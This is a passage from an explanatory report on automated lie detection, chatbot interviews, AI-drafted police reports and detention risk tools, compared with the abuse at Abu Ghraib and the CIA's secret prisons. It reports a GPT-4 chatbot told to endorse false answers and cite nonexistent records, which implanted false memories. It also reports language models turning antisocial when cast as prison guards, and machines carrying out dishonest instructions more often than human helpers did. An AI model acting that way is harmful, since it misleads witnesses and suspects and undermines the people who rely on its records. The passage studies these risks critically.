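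The officers had no formal training in using the kiosk. They did not consistently look at the flags, and some did not know about the tablet that displayed them. One thought that "voice quality" meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer. This did not harm applicants, since they also had an ordinary interview and the kiosk did not affect the outcome, but the officers' oversight would have been a poor safeguard in regular use.

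The accuracy figures for AVATAR come from its developers, and they have fallen over time. Douglas Derrick told Security Today (2011) that it had been about 89% accurate in the laboratory. HotAir's *The future of border security* (2018) reports that his colleague Aaron Elkins put the figure at 60% to 75%, and sometimes 80%. In a Warsaw test, half of a group of border guards packed mock bombs, and the kiosk flagged all of them along with some innocent guards. These tests were small. Elkins's slides, *Automated Credibility Assessment for Border Security*, describe one experiment with 60 people, half of them students, and another with four pretend terrorists. San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) reports that no agency was using the kiosk officially that year, though Canada and Singapore were running trials.

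#### People and polygraphs

People are poor lie detectors too, which is the main argument for these machines. Nunamaker (2009), in *Deception Detection Techniques for Rapid Screening*, puts human accuracy at about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. He says professionals also perform poorly, and that people's confidence in their judgement doesn't indicate whether it is right. Nunamaker led the AVATAR research, so he had a stake in the comparison.

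The evidence for the polygraph, which records pulse, blood pressure and breathing, is mixed. O'Shea and colleagues cite a 1985 review that found only ten of 250 studies rigorous enough to include. Under very narrow conditions the standard test did significantly better than chance, but it still produced substantial numbers of false positives, false negatives and inconclusive results. According to MIT Technology Review, the psychology behind the AI systems is even flimsier than the research behind the polygraph. The percentages are hard to compare because the stakes differ, and a volunteer lying about soap powder risks nothing.

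If officers are right only 54% of the time about whether someone is lying, they cannot check a deception score by watching the traveller's face. They can open the suitcase or phone the traveller's employer, but they could do that without the score, and far too many travellers are flagged for them to do it every time.

### Programs that ask the questions

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) experimented with a computer interrogator in the early 1980s. Vice's *The CIA Used Artificial Intelligence to Interrogate Its Own Agents* describes a declassified document from 1983 in which a program called Analiza questions one of the agency's own people, under the name Joe Hardesty. The program stored his answers, drew on a bank of prepared questions and tracked how hostile or talkative he seemed in order to probe his weak points. Reason's *Revealed* adds that it searched his replies for key words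 and phrases.

When Hardesty denied working for the CIA, Analiza's responses included a question about why he persisted in lying and a warning that he might not leave the country for a long time. The program accused him of lying even though it worked from key words and could hardly have determined whether he was. The document suggests using such programs to prepare recruits for interrogation, and neither account mentions a real detainee.

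In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery at a shop and divided them into four equal groups. The control group had no interview. The second group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. A scripted chatbot asked the third group the same questions. A chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 asked the fourth group those questions and also commented on their answers. Everyone then answered questions about what they had seen, and most did so again a week later.

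| Type of interview | False memories out of five, same day | False memories out of five, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 (11%) | 1.02 (20%) |
| Written form | 1.08 (22%) | 1.46 (29%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (27%) | 1.42 (28%) |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 1.82 (36%) | 1.84 (37%) |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading details, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe the 36% as a share of users. Leading questions on a plain form doubled the number of false memories. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, so the chat format alone probably did little harm. The GPT-4 chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either, and people in that group were about twice as confident in them as the control group. Over the week, the GPT-4 group went from having more than three times as many false memories as the control group to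 1.8 times as many, because the control group had developed more.

The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to endorse false answers, so their experiment shows what a badly instructed interviewer can do, not how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead someone. It also had no human interviewer for comparison, and a police officer who made the same comments might have done as much damage.

In a newer experiment with 180 participants, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots could also create false memories by inserting small pieces of misinformation into a conversation about an article. Participants became less confident about accurate details too, according to PsyPost, which notes that the study tested only immediate recall of material with no personal relevance. The MIT Media Lab reports another experiment in which AI-generated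 videos made from altered pictures roughly doubled false recollections. All three studies come from the same laboratory, so independent replication would make the findings more convincing.

#### How a false detail gets into a statement

One of the misleading questions was whether a security camera faced the place where the robbers dropped off their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. A witness trying to remember the camera may not question whether there was a car. When one participant said yes, the GPT-4 chatbot replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle. By then the participant had heard about the car several times from an interviewer that seemed to know the facts. People often remember a detail but forget where they got it, so a witness can later falsely remember seeing the car.

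A false claim about the evidence can mislead even someone who starts with an accurate memory. Another participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo, and none did. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. A suspect under arrest has a further reason to give way, because denial looks pointless if the police seem to have proof already, and a confession may seem the quickest way to end the questioning.

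Paul Heaton, a criminologist, tried the tactic on ChatGPT. Amanda Knox, whom Italian police questioned for 53 hours over five days in 2007, recounts in The Free Press how he accused the chatbot of breaking into his messaging app. Bargaining and threats failed, but it agreed to sign a confession after he falsely claimed that an employee of OpenAI, its maker, had confirmed the flaw. The exchange shows how hard it is to answer a claim about evidence that one cannot inspect, though it reveals little about human suspects because a chatbot does not fear prison.

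#### What a summary leaves out

A summary might include the sentence "The witness confirmed that a camera covered the place where the robbers left their car." This accurately reports a witness's "yes" to the question above, but a supervisor reading it would not learn that the interviewer brought up the car. A summary might also omit the other witness's first doubts about the tattoo or the chatbot's false claim about the records.

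A full transcript contains all of this. The supervisor can read it and note who first mentioned each important detail. But they would still need to watch the robbery video to discover that there was no car.

The British Home Office has tested a language model that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. In a 2024 pilot, it saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN. Specialists checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even so, 23% of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. The Home Office had not yet put the tool into regular use.

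In April 2026 a Home Office minister assured Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence in each case (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). But the 23-minute saving came from spending less time on the transcripts. If officials read every transcript in full, much of that saving should disappear, and if they don't, they depend on the summary to include whatever matters.

A summary that looks thorough can be hard to distrust. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared AI-drafted disaster reports with professional ones. The AI drafts on Cyclone Idai covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional reports, but they more often omitted their date and issuing organisation, and they contained few of the official figures. The study recommends that reviewers check figures, dates and sources rather than headings.

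#### The case for a script

An interviewing program can ask everyone the same questions in the same words, however long the queue. Officers in Nogales did eight to ten interviews a day, and asking one applicant more follow-up questions meant making others wait. In the second AVATAR test, which let applicants choose their language, 47% answered in Spanish. A program can also save every question and answer, which gives a supervisor far more to check than an officer's notes do.

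Some of these advantages depend on a fixed script. An agency can remove leading questions from a script before anyone hears them, but if it misses one, the program will ask everyone it interviews that question. If a language model composes its own comments, nobody can read them all in advance, so someone has to check them afterwards.

No police force or army in the cases above is known to have left a system to question suspects unattended. iBorderCtrl was designed to interview travellers without an officer present, but in the laboratory test a person controlled the avatar. In Nogales, officers monitored the interviews, according to Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*. Agencies often keep interrogation methods secret, so undocumented cases may exist.

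### Police reports drafted by software

American police already use language models to write reports. The most popular tool is Draft One, made by Axon, the country's largest supplier of body-worn cameras to police. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. One sheriff's office in Florida had produced more than 3,000 reports with the tool in about four months.

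Draft One turns the audio from an officer's camera into a written account. It does not use the video, so it leaves gaps for the officer to add what they saw. The officer is supposed to correct any mistakes, sign a statement that they have reviewed the text, and copy it into the police report. The original draft disappears when they close the window.

EFF notes that a suspect may say "yeah" just to show that he is listening, and asks whether the software would record this as agreement or even a confession. If it did, a supervisor could catch the mistake by checking the camera recording. But without the software's draft, the supervisor could not tell whether the software had made the mistake and the officer had missed it, or the officer had added it. EFF warned in December 2025 that an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the software, and that this would be hard to disprove.

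An Axon product manager said the company did not store drafts "by design", to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches". Without stored drafts, a police chief also cannot find out how often officers correct them. Axon told one Colorado department about a bug that had at least three times let officers bypass safeguards against submitting a report unread.

Axon replied that officers must edit, review and approve every report, and that police have always kept only the final version. Its response in *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* adds that an unalterable log records each use of Draft One. The company had also recently let agencies export figures on how many drafts each officer generated and submitted. These figures should make it easier to find out who uses the tool, but they don't measure the drafts' accuracy. Axon's comparison with ordinary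 reports is weak, as EFF argues, because an officer's own rough draft has only one author.

#### Keeping the first draft

A 2025 California law, SB 524, requires police to disclose on a report whether AI wrote any of it and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. While the bill was before the legislature, EFF said that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer and requires officers to certify that they checked the report for accuracy, but EFF mentions no duty to keep the draft. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse any police narrative written with AI.

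A supervisor can compare the draft, the final report and the recording to see which errors the officer corrected and which stayed in. Hundreds of unedited drafts would be a reason to ask whether officers read them. As with override rates, the number alone would not prove that they hadn't, because some drafts may need no correction.

Officers have to confirm that the report matches their recollection, but they do so after reading the draft. The experiments by Chan and colleagues suggest that a confident account can change what people remember, although the experiments did not test police officers or written reports. Officers could write down what they remember before opening the draft, which would give them a more independent record to compare it with.

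Police want these tools mainly to reduce the time they spend on paperwork. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of another drafting system, reports that users estimated the system saved them almost 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time. Results for Draft One are mixed, and EFF says some agencies found no real saving. Reported savings can also be misleading, because an officer who doesn't check the draft will appear to save the most time.

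### The Derbyshire Copilot investigation

In October 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, disclosed that it was investigating a detective in Derbyshire over the use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The detective is alleged to have used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and to have entered sensitive operational and personal data into it. The IOPC has told the detective that the investigation concerns alleged gross misconduct, the most serious category, but it has made no finding.

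Derbyshire Constabulary had authorised Copilot in May 2025 to help officers draft reports and summarise information, provided they entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. An internal review raised concerns about the detective, and the force referred the case to the watchdog on 23 June 2026. According to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over 'inappropriate' use of AI* (2026), the investigation began in August and covers about 13 months of the detective's Copilot use.

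In British policing, a policy decision is a recorded choice about how to run an investigation, together with the reasons for it. Supervisors and courts rely on those reasons to judge whether the detective considered the evidence properly. If software wrote the reasons, they might be sensible yet reveal nothing about what the detective had considered, and a supervisor reading the file probably couldn't tell.

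The IOPC has another AI-related gross misconduct investigation under way and knows of cases that forces have dealt with internally. In the same month, IOPC director general Rachel Watson warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct by accident if the rules were unclear. She asked for training in using AI at work and said it would be concerning if some forces still had no AI policy.

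## Interrogation by people with little supervision

Software can distort what a detainee says, but guards and interrogators have also abused detainees without it. The best-documented recent case is Abu Ghraib, a prison outside Baghdad where American soldiers mistreated Iraqis in late 2003. People made all the decisions that led to the abuse, and official inquiries recorded who gave orders, who was trained, who kept records and who came to check on the prison. Some of the conditions they described can also arise where an automated system is used.

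### What happened at Abu Ghraib

The fullest account is the U.S. Army's *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade*, which Major General Antonio Taguba submitted in March 2004. He drew on about 50 witness statements, interviews with commanders, and photographs and videos that prison staff had taken. He found that between October and December 2003 several guards had beaten and sexually humiliated detainees in Tier 1-A, a section for people of interest to military intelligence. Some of the guards confessed.

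Two more inquiries reported that August. Lieutenant General Anthony Jones and Major General George Fay counted 44 incidents of abuse and found that military intelligence staff had taken part in some of them. According to Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'*, they also found that employees of CACI, a company that supplied interrogators, had joined in the torture and encouraged it. A panel led by James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, concluded that senior Pentagon leaders were partly responsible.

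Before any of these inquiries, two teams of military experts had visited Iraq and given commanders opposite advice. Major General Geoffrey Miller, who commanded the Guantanamo Bay detention camp, came in early September 2003, and his team recommended that guards take an active part in preparing detainees for interrogation. Major General Donald Ryder, the Army's senior military policeman, came in October and recommended keeping the guards' work clearly separate from the interrogators'. Guards who unsettle detainees for questioning make a prison harder to run, because it runs more smoothly when detainees are calm.

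Ryder's team believed that nobody had told the guards to change their routine. Taguba agreed that the brigade and its commanders had received no such order, but found that interrogators had made the request lower in the chain of command.

### Two commanders

The guards belonged to a military police brigade under Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, and the interrogators worked with a military intelligence brigade under Colonel Thomas Pappas. Taguba found friction between the two commanders and no clear division of responsibility. Soldiers at the lowest levels worked out the arrangements among themselves.

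On 19 November 2003 the military headquarters in Iraq put Pappas in charge of the prison and gave him tactical control of the guards. Taguba thought this unsound, because police and intelligence officers have different aims. Neither brigade took much notice of the order, and both commanders behaved as if Karpinski's brigade were still responsible for the detainees. The order did not start the abuse, which had begun in October, but it left unclear who should stop it.

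Sergeant Javal Davis, a guard and one of the suspects, said he had seen soldiers make prisoners do things he considered morally questionable. He did not report it because he assumed somebody would have spoken up if it broke the rules, and because the wing belonged to military intelligence, whose staff seemed to approve. Davis had an obvious reason to blame the interrogators, but Taguba compared several statements and accepted that interrogators had asked guards to prepare detainees for questioning.

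Contractors made it even less clear who was responsible. Civilians from CACI and another company, Titan, worked at the prison as interrogators and interpreters. Taguba's team saw civilians moving freely around the detainee area without proper supervision, some of them in military clothing. If one of them made a request, a guard might not have known whether that person had any authority over him, or who to ask.

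### Pressure for answers

Davis said that interrogators told guards to make sure a detainee had a bad night, and then praised the results, saying, "Good job, they're breaking down real fast." Specialist Sabrina Harman, another suspect, said her job was to keep detainees awake. On these accounts, the interrogators judged the guards by how readily detainees talked, which they could see the next day, and had less reason to ask what the guards had done.

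Taguba found no direct evidence that guards took part in the interrogations. Much of the mistreatment happened in the cells, so even a complete recording of the questioning would have missed it. A transcript of a machine-led interview would also miss anything done to a detainee before the questions started.

Davis also said that the requests were never in writing, and that the corporal who ran the tier complained about this. Specialist Jason Kennel said that intelligence staff told guards to take away detainees' mattresses, sheets and clothes. He thought they needed to give him paperwork if they wanted that done. Someone later told him that guards could not do anything to embarrass the prisoners, though it is unclear whether his objection prompted this. Expecting paperwork was sensible, because a person who has to sign an order can expect to answer for it later.

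Poor screening made the pressure more dangerous. Military intelligence officers told the International Committee of the Red Cross that they estimated, from their impressions, that coalition forces had arrested most of the people they were holding in Iraq by mistake. If that was even roughly right, interrogators were often demanding information from people who had none. An interrogator who assumes the arrest was correct will tend to take "I don't know" for resistance and press harder, so a false positive can lead directly to abuse.

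Taguba also questioned Miller's advice because Miller's team had used Guantanamo's procedures as a baseline. Abu Ghraib held many ordinary Iraqi criminals, whose intelligence value was likely to differ from that of Guantanamo's detainees.

#### Getting out

Release was slow even for people who should not have been there. Karpinski estimated that more than 60% of detainees were accused of crimes against the coalition, and this was the fastest-growing group. The Army could free one of them only after military magistrates had screened the detainee and a board of three senior officers had then reviewed the case. Major General Barbara Fast, the senior intelligence officer on the board, had the final say. According to Karpinski, Fast routinely refused to release people whom the board no longer considered a threat.

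Karpinski was defending her own record, and Taguba gives no figures for these refusals. But he agreed that the process took too long and added to the overcrowding. The officer who made the final decision could reject a finding that someone was safe, much as immigration officers rejected their risk tool's advice to release people.

### Untrained and outnumbered guards

The battalion that guarded Abu Ghraib and the company in charge of Tier 1-A had received no training in detention before leaving for Iraq. They had also received very little instruction in the Geneva Conventions. Military police at Guantanamo, by contrast, had received ten days of training in running a detention facility. Taguba found that the brigade's leaders knew their soldiers lacked training but never asked the Army's prison specialists to provide it. They relied instead on reservists who had worked as prison guards at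 home.

The leaders also had a warning in May 2003, when four soldiers from the same battalion kicked and beat detainees at Camp Bucca, another prison in Iraq. Soldiers from a different company reported them, and the Army brought charges, which Karpinski supported. Taguba found no evidence that she or the battalion's commander then retrained anyone or reminded the other soldiers of the rules.

Abu Ghraib usually held 6,000 to 7,000 people and had one battalion to guard them, though Army doctrine assumed that a battalion could handle about 4,000. Another full battalion was guarding about 100 high-value detainees elsewhere. The guards at Abu Ghraib also lived under frequent mortar attack, and many had expected to go home months earlier.

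Training would have helped, but the lack of it can explain only part of the abuse. Nobody needs a course to know that beating a prisoner is wrong, and Davis said he had moral doubts at the time. But a course could have given him a clear idea of which requests to refuse and whom to tell about them.

### Missing records and hidden detainees

The guards often did not know exactly whom they were holding. They recorded each transfer between compounds on a form that clerks were supposed to process within 24 hours, but processing could take four days. The Army's manual required guards to check every detainee's identity band twice a day, but the battalion did so twice a week. The brigade also had a computerised register of detainees and a biometric system. Staff at all its prisons entered arrivals and departures, but often late, so the computer records did not accurately show who was there.

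Guards' logbooks contained flippant comments, and Taguba saw no sign that anyone higher in the chain of command had read them. The guards' own photographs and videos, which nobody had asked for, were the most useful record of the abuse.

Guards at the brigade's prisons held some people brought in by other government agencies and deliberately did not record who they were or why they were there. Staff called them "ghost detainees". At least once, guards at Abu Ghraib moved six to eight of them around the prison to hide them from a visiting Red Cross team. Taguba called hiding them deceptive and a violation of international law.

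The Red Cross visitors got inside the prison, but they would have needed a reliable list of detainees to discover that people were missing. Ryder's experts were looking for possible human rights problems, and many of the abuses happened during or close to their stay in Iraq, yet they concluded that the guards' routine had not changed. Commanders could honestly have told them that there was no order to change it, because the requests had gone to individual guards by word of mouth.

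There was also secrecy inside the building, and guards cannot report breaches of rules they have never seen. Davis said soldiers told him that Tier 1-A had different rules from the rest of the prison, but he never saw them in writing.

The brigade investigated escapes and shootings, and its investigators kept finding the same faults. Karpinski approved their recommendations and ordered changes, but Taguba found no evidence that most of the orders had any effect, or that anyone checked. He thought acting on them might have prevented later escapes and some of the abuse. Karpinski had a chance to rebut his findings in the Army Inspector General's *Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski*. The inspectors upheld a charge of dereliction of duty, but not the claims that she had misled Taguba's inquiry or disobeyed a lawful order.

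### Contempt for detainees

People often say prison abuse happens because guards stop seeing detainees as human beings. The photographs from Tier 1-A do show contempt. Guards posed with naked prisoners, and someone wrote an accusation on one man's leg before photographing him.

The evidence that contempt led the guards to abuse people is weaker than the findings on command or records, because the contempt may instead have grown as they got used to the abuse. Taguba's findings don't settle which came first, but they do show that guards had little to remind them of detainees' rights. Neither the camp rules nor the Geneva Conventions were on display at any of the brigade's prisons, in English or in the detainees' language, although several earlier investigations had pointed this out.

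### The CIA's secret prisons

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects at secret sites in other countries. Unlike the abuse in Tier 1-A, this programme had the approval of the agency's headquarters and government lawyers. Kennel's test would have failed there, because the agency could have given paperwork to an interrogator who asked for it.

In December 2014 the US Senate's intelligence committee published a summary of its investigation into the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. It concluded that the CIA had held some people who did not meet the legal standard for detention. It also criticised the role of contractors who had helped design the interrogation methods, used them on detainees and then judged whether they worked. The CIA accepted that it had managed the early programme badly and that the contractors should not have assessed their own work.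 It rejected the committee's conclusion that any valuable intelligence from the interrogations could have been obtained in other ways.

Secrecy made that argument hard to resolve. Only a small circle of people could compare what detainees said with what the agency already knew, and those best placed to judge the methods were also selling them.

### Which conditions made the difference

The inquiries cannot show how much each condition contributed, because they were not experiments, but comparing different parts of the brigade offers some clues. All of its units had gone to Iraq without specific training in running prisons, and other sites were also overcrowded, yet the photographed abuse took place in one tier. According to Davis, that tier differed from the others because interrogators took an interest in it and it had its own unwritten rules. This suggests that pressure for answers and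 secrecy did more harm than poor training alone.

The beatings at Camp Bucca, however, followed a transport mission, and Taguba mentions no interrogator who asked for them. Badly led soldiers can evidently abuse prisoners even when nobody is seeking information. Abuse may also have occurred in other places where nobody took photographs, in which case Tier 1-A looks more exceptional than it was.

Conditions don't determine what an individual will do. Other soldiers knew about the pressure on detainees in Tier 1-A, and some of them later gave evidence.

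### The lawsuit against CACI

Three former detainees, the school principal Suhail Al Shimari, the fruit vendor Asa'ad Zuba'e and the journalist Salah Al-Ejaili, have been suing the contractor CACI since 2008. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from the organisation that represents them, describes two trials. In April 2024 the first jury could not agree on a verdict. That November a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring in torture and in cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages. CACI has always denied wrongdoing.

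A federal appeals court upheld the $42 million verdict in March 2026. The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law. In June, the Supreme Court held in a different case, *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, that courts may not use this law to create new claims for violations of international norms. The ruling left claims for, at most, three offences that English law recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating a safe conduct and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

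The plaintiffs argued that their claims corresponded to piracy because CACI, like a pirate, had committed cruel acts for profit, without a government's authorisation and beyond the jurisdiction of any foreign sovereign (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I*, 2026). The Fourth Circuit had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March. But on 28 August, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), it reversed the judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. One judge added that piracy means robbery at sea, and that if these claims counted, any modern human rights violation would.

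The August ruling was about whether the law allows such a claim, and the judges did not find that the jury had misjudged the evidence. On 30 November 2026 the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026).

CACI had also asked the courts to make the US government cover any damages it had to pay. The Fourth Circuit dismissed that claim as moot because there was no longer a judgment to cover. Although a jury had held CACI responsible, neither the company nor the government owed the men anything under the ruling, more than two decades after the abuse.

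### Obedience and prison experiments

Psychologists have run experiments to find out why ordinary people hurt those in their power. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. The stranger was an actor, and nobody received a shock. Many volunteers continued to the end because an experimenter told them to.

In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell when the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone. This suggests that people can be crueller when an authority is close by than when they are left alone. Supervision therefore protects a detainee only if the supervisor wants to protect him. Nobody in their own command restrained the guards in Tier 1-A at Abu Ghraib, but the guards said they heard regularly from interrogators who wanted results.

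In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, college students played guards and prisoners in a simulated prison. The researchers stopped it after the guards began abusing the prisoners. Archival research later showed that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to behave and had urged a reluctant one to be tougher. This weakened the conclusion, which teachers had for decades presented as proven, that the role of guard is enough to make a decent person cruel.

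With the coaching included, the experiment resembles Abu Ghraib more closely than the traditional account of it did. In both prisons, someone in authority let the guards know how he wanted prisoners treated. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that guards turn cruel by themselves, and better evidence that they respond to encouragement.

#### Language models as guards

In *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), Campedelli and colleagues repeated the idea with language models, which played guards and prisoners in 2,000 conversations across 200 scenarios. They varied the characters' personalities, among other things, to find out what drives persuasion and toxic or antisocial behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that the personalities affected both. But antisocial behaviour also appeared when the researchers only assigned the roles.

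The survey draws a parallel with the original experiments on people. That parallel needs caution, given what is now known about the coaching at Stanford. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many brutal prison guards in novels and films and many retellings of the Stanford experiment. A model given the role of guard may be continuing a familiar story. It doesn't work night shifts, fear mortar fire or have a sergeant to please, so its behaviour is weak evidence of why Davis or Harman acted as they did.

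The result is more useful to an agency that wants a language model to question or supervise detainees. A role with power over another person may be enough to make the model hostile, even if nobody instructs it to be. The agency would have to test the model in that exact role, with the personality it plans to use, because polite behaviour elsewhere may not carry over.

### Handing a task to a machine

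Someone who uses an automated system is closer to the interrogator who set a goal by telling a guard to give a detainee a bad night, but left the method to the guard. Köbis and colleagues studied a much milder version of this in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants earned more money for reporting a higher die roll. They were more likely to cheat when they could give a machine a broad goal, such as putting profit ahead of accuracy, and let it do the reporting than when they reported the roll themselves.

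A vague goal lets people get a dishonest result without giving a dishonest instruction. In the experiments, machines also carried out openly dishonest instructions more often than human helpers did. Specific safeguards reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The stakes were small sums of money and no detainee could suffer from the lie, so these results can't show how an immigration officer would behave. But they are consistent with the change to ICE's risk tool, which let officials increase detentions without ordering staff to detain any particular person.

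### What carries over to automated screening

An agency that replaced some human contact with software could remove some opportunities for people to abuse detainees in anger after a mortar attack, humiliate them for enjoyment or take souvenir photographs. It would also remove the people who might object. Kennel thought an improper request needed paperwork, and the soldiers at Camp Bucca reported a beating, whereas a fixed scoring rule applies whatever points its owner assigns.

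The other conditions carry over to different degrees. The comparisons below are analogies, and no study has tested them together.

| Condition at Abu Ghraib or the CIA's sites | Nearest equivalent in automated screening | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The agency refuses to explain how its tool scores people | Fully |
| Unclear responsibility | Supplier, agency and reviewer each expect another to catch mistakes | Fully, and software adds one more party |
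| Pressure for answers | Targets for arrests, detentions or finished cases | Through the staff who set up and use the tool |
| Untrained guards | Reviewers who do not know how often the tool is wrong | Fully |
| Missing records | Logs or drafts that the agency does not keep | Partly, since software can record every step |
| No effective outside visitor | Outsiders who cannot test the tool or see its results | Partly, since testing need not involve entering a prison |
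| Contempt for detainees | Reviewers who see only a name and a score | Partly, since distance can cause indifference but not sadism |

Software can also spread a bad practice much faster than people can. The unwritten rules of Tier 1-A passed from one soldier to another. When an agency changes a national tool, every office that uses it gets the new rule at once, including offices whose staff would have refused a spoken request. But a software change can leave a dated record that investigators can use later, as Hausman did with ICE's risk tool.

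Taguba could name the soldiers in the photographs and the officers who should have supervised them. It is harder to assign responsibility when an AI tool wrongly recommends detention. The programmer may never have heard of the detainee, the manager who chose the cut-off may have left, and the reviewer can say that the score was high. Each of them can believe, as Davis did, that somebody else would have spoken up if anything were wrong.

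### ICE's recruiting error

In 2025 an automated tool apparently helped to put insufficiently trained people in the field, one of the conditions Taguba had criticised. ICE was trying to hire 10,000 new officers by the end of the year and offered signing bonuses of $50,000. Recruits with law enforcement experience needed only four weeks of online training, while everyone else had to attend an eight-week course in person at a federal training centre in Georgia.

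ICE used an AI tool to identify experienced applicants by their résumés. Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained*, which summarizes an NBC News report, says the tool looked for words such as "officer". It reportedly accepted compliance officers as experienced, along with people who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers. Many of them took the short training course, and some reached field offices without proper training.

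The account comes from anonymous officials, and the Department of Homeland Security has not commented on it. Nobody has said publicly how many recruits were affected. ICE found the mistake in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring drive. It then assigned people to read the résumés and called the recruits back for the full course.

A human check would have been unusually easy here. A reader can see in seconds that a compliance officer at a bank is not a police officer, and a phone call can confirm an applicant's past employment. The hiring target probably made a shortcut attractive, because every recruit the tool passed reached the field at least four weeks sooner.

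Police1 does not report that any of these recruits mistreated a detainee. But ICE relies on its officers to catch wrong face matches and unjustified recommendations to detain. If a tool wrongly classifies a recruit as experienced, it weakens that check.

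## Legal duties of human review, disclosure and appeal

If a reviewer approves a wrong recommendation to detain someone, the mistake may never come to light. Detention prevents the agency from checking its forecast against what the person would have done if released. The detainee can appeal, but may not know that there was a forecast.

### Mistakes that leave no record

Suppose a tool forecasts whether people will miss their immigration hearings. Each case ends in one of four ways:

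| Decision | What the person does, or would have done if released | Was the decision right? | What the agency sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Attends the hearing | Yes | A person at a hearing |
| Release | Absconds | No | A missed hearing |
| Detain | Would have absconded | Yes | A person in custody |
| Detain | Would have attended | No | A person in custody |

The last two rows look the same in the agency's records, which is the selective labels problem again.

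An agency that tries to learn from such records will tend to become stricter. For example, it might detain 100 people, 70 of whom would have attended their hearings, and release another 100, ten of whom abscond. The next year, to avoid further embarrassment, it detains 50 more people out of a similar group of 200, including eight who would have absconded. Its recorded failures fall from ten to two, while the number of people it detains needlessly rises from 70 to 112, an increase that no record shows.

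Developers who train a model on these records face the same gap. If officers released people with old convictions only when those people impressed them in person, the model may learn that old convictions hardly matter and so underestimate the risk from others with the same record.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a partial remedy for places where cases are assigned to reviewers more or less at random. Lenient reviewers release some people whom strict ones would have detained, and what those people do afterwards shows whether the strict reviewers were right. The method needs some lenient reviewers, and after June 2017 ICE's New York office released too few people for anyone to learn much from them.

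Mistaken identity is easier to prove than a mistaken prediction. An alibi can clear a misidentified person who is still in jail, as Angela Lipps's bank records did, but a detainee held for what they were expected to do cannot offer one.

### Appeals against a system nobody mentioned

A detainee who appeals may be able to show that a score rested on a wrong fact, such as an old conviction the agency entered twice, but only if they know there was a score. Otherwise they will talk about their family and job, and will not think to ask whether the agency's records are correct.

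ICE used its translation tool for a year before the public inventory listed it as in use. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that ICE, "intentionally or not", had hidden from the public a high-impact tool used in immigration interviews. He praised the new inventory entry, however, for naming the supplier and the risks.

Individual officers may have told people that software was translating their answers. If they didn't, someone whose answer was mistranslated would have had trouble finding out why the record was wrong. The written record would be in fluent English, and a judge who saw that it conflicted with later testimony might conclude that the person had lied. A lawyer who knew about the software could ask for any recording and have an interpreter check it.

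The law gives criminal defendants more protection because prosecutors must share certain evidence with the defence before trial (discovery). In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information about the face recognition system that had produced his name, including its error rates. But the defence can use this protection only if it learns that police ran a face recognition search, and the ACLU says the officers who sought Kimberlee Williams's arrest concealed that they had run one.

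The prospect of discovery can also influence which tools an agency buys. Peter Hatch, an official at Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch that handles criminal cases, said that AI inputs and outputs are subject to discovery and that investigators must document their use of AI. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says*, the branch therefore looks for tools whose outputs it can audit and trace to source documents. Hatch contrasted this with the work of border officers, who have special powers that do not require probable cause. Immigration detainees generally lack a criminal defendant's right to discovery, so an agency has less reason to expect anyone to question the tools it uses on them.

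### The European Union's AI Act

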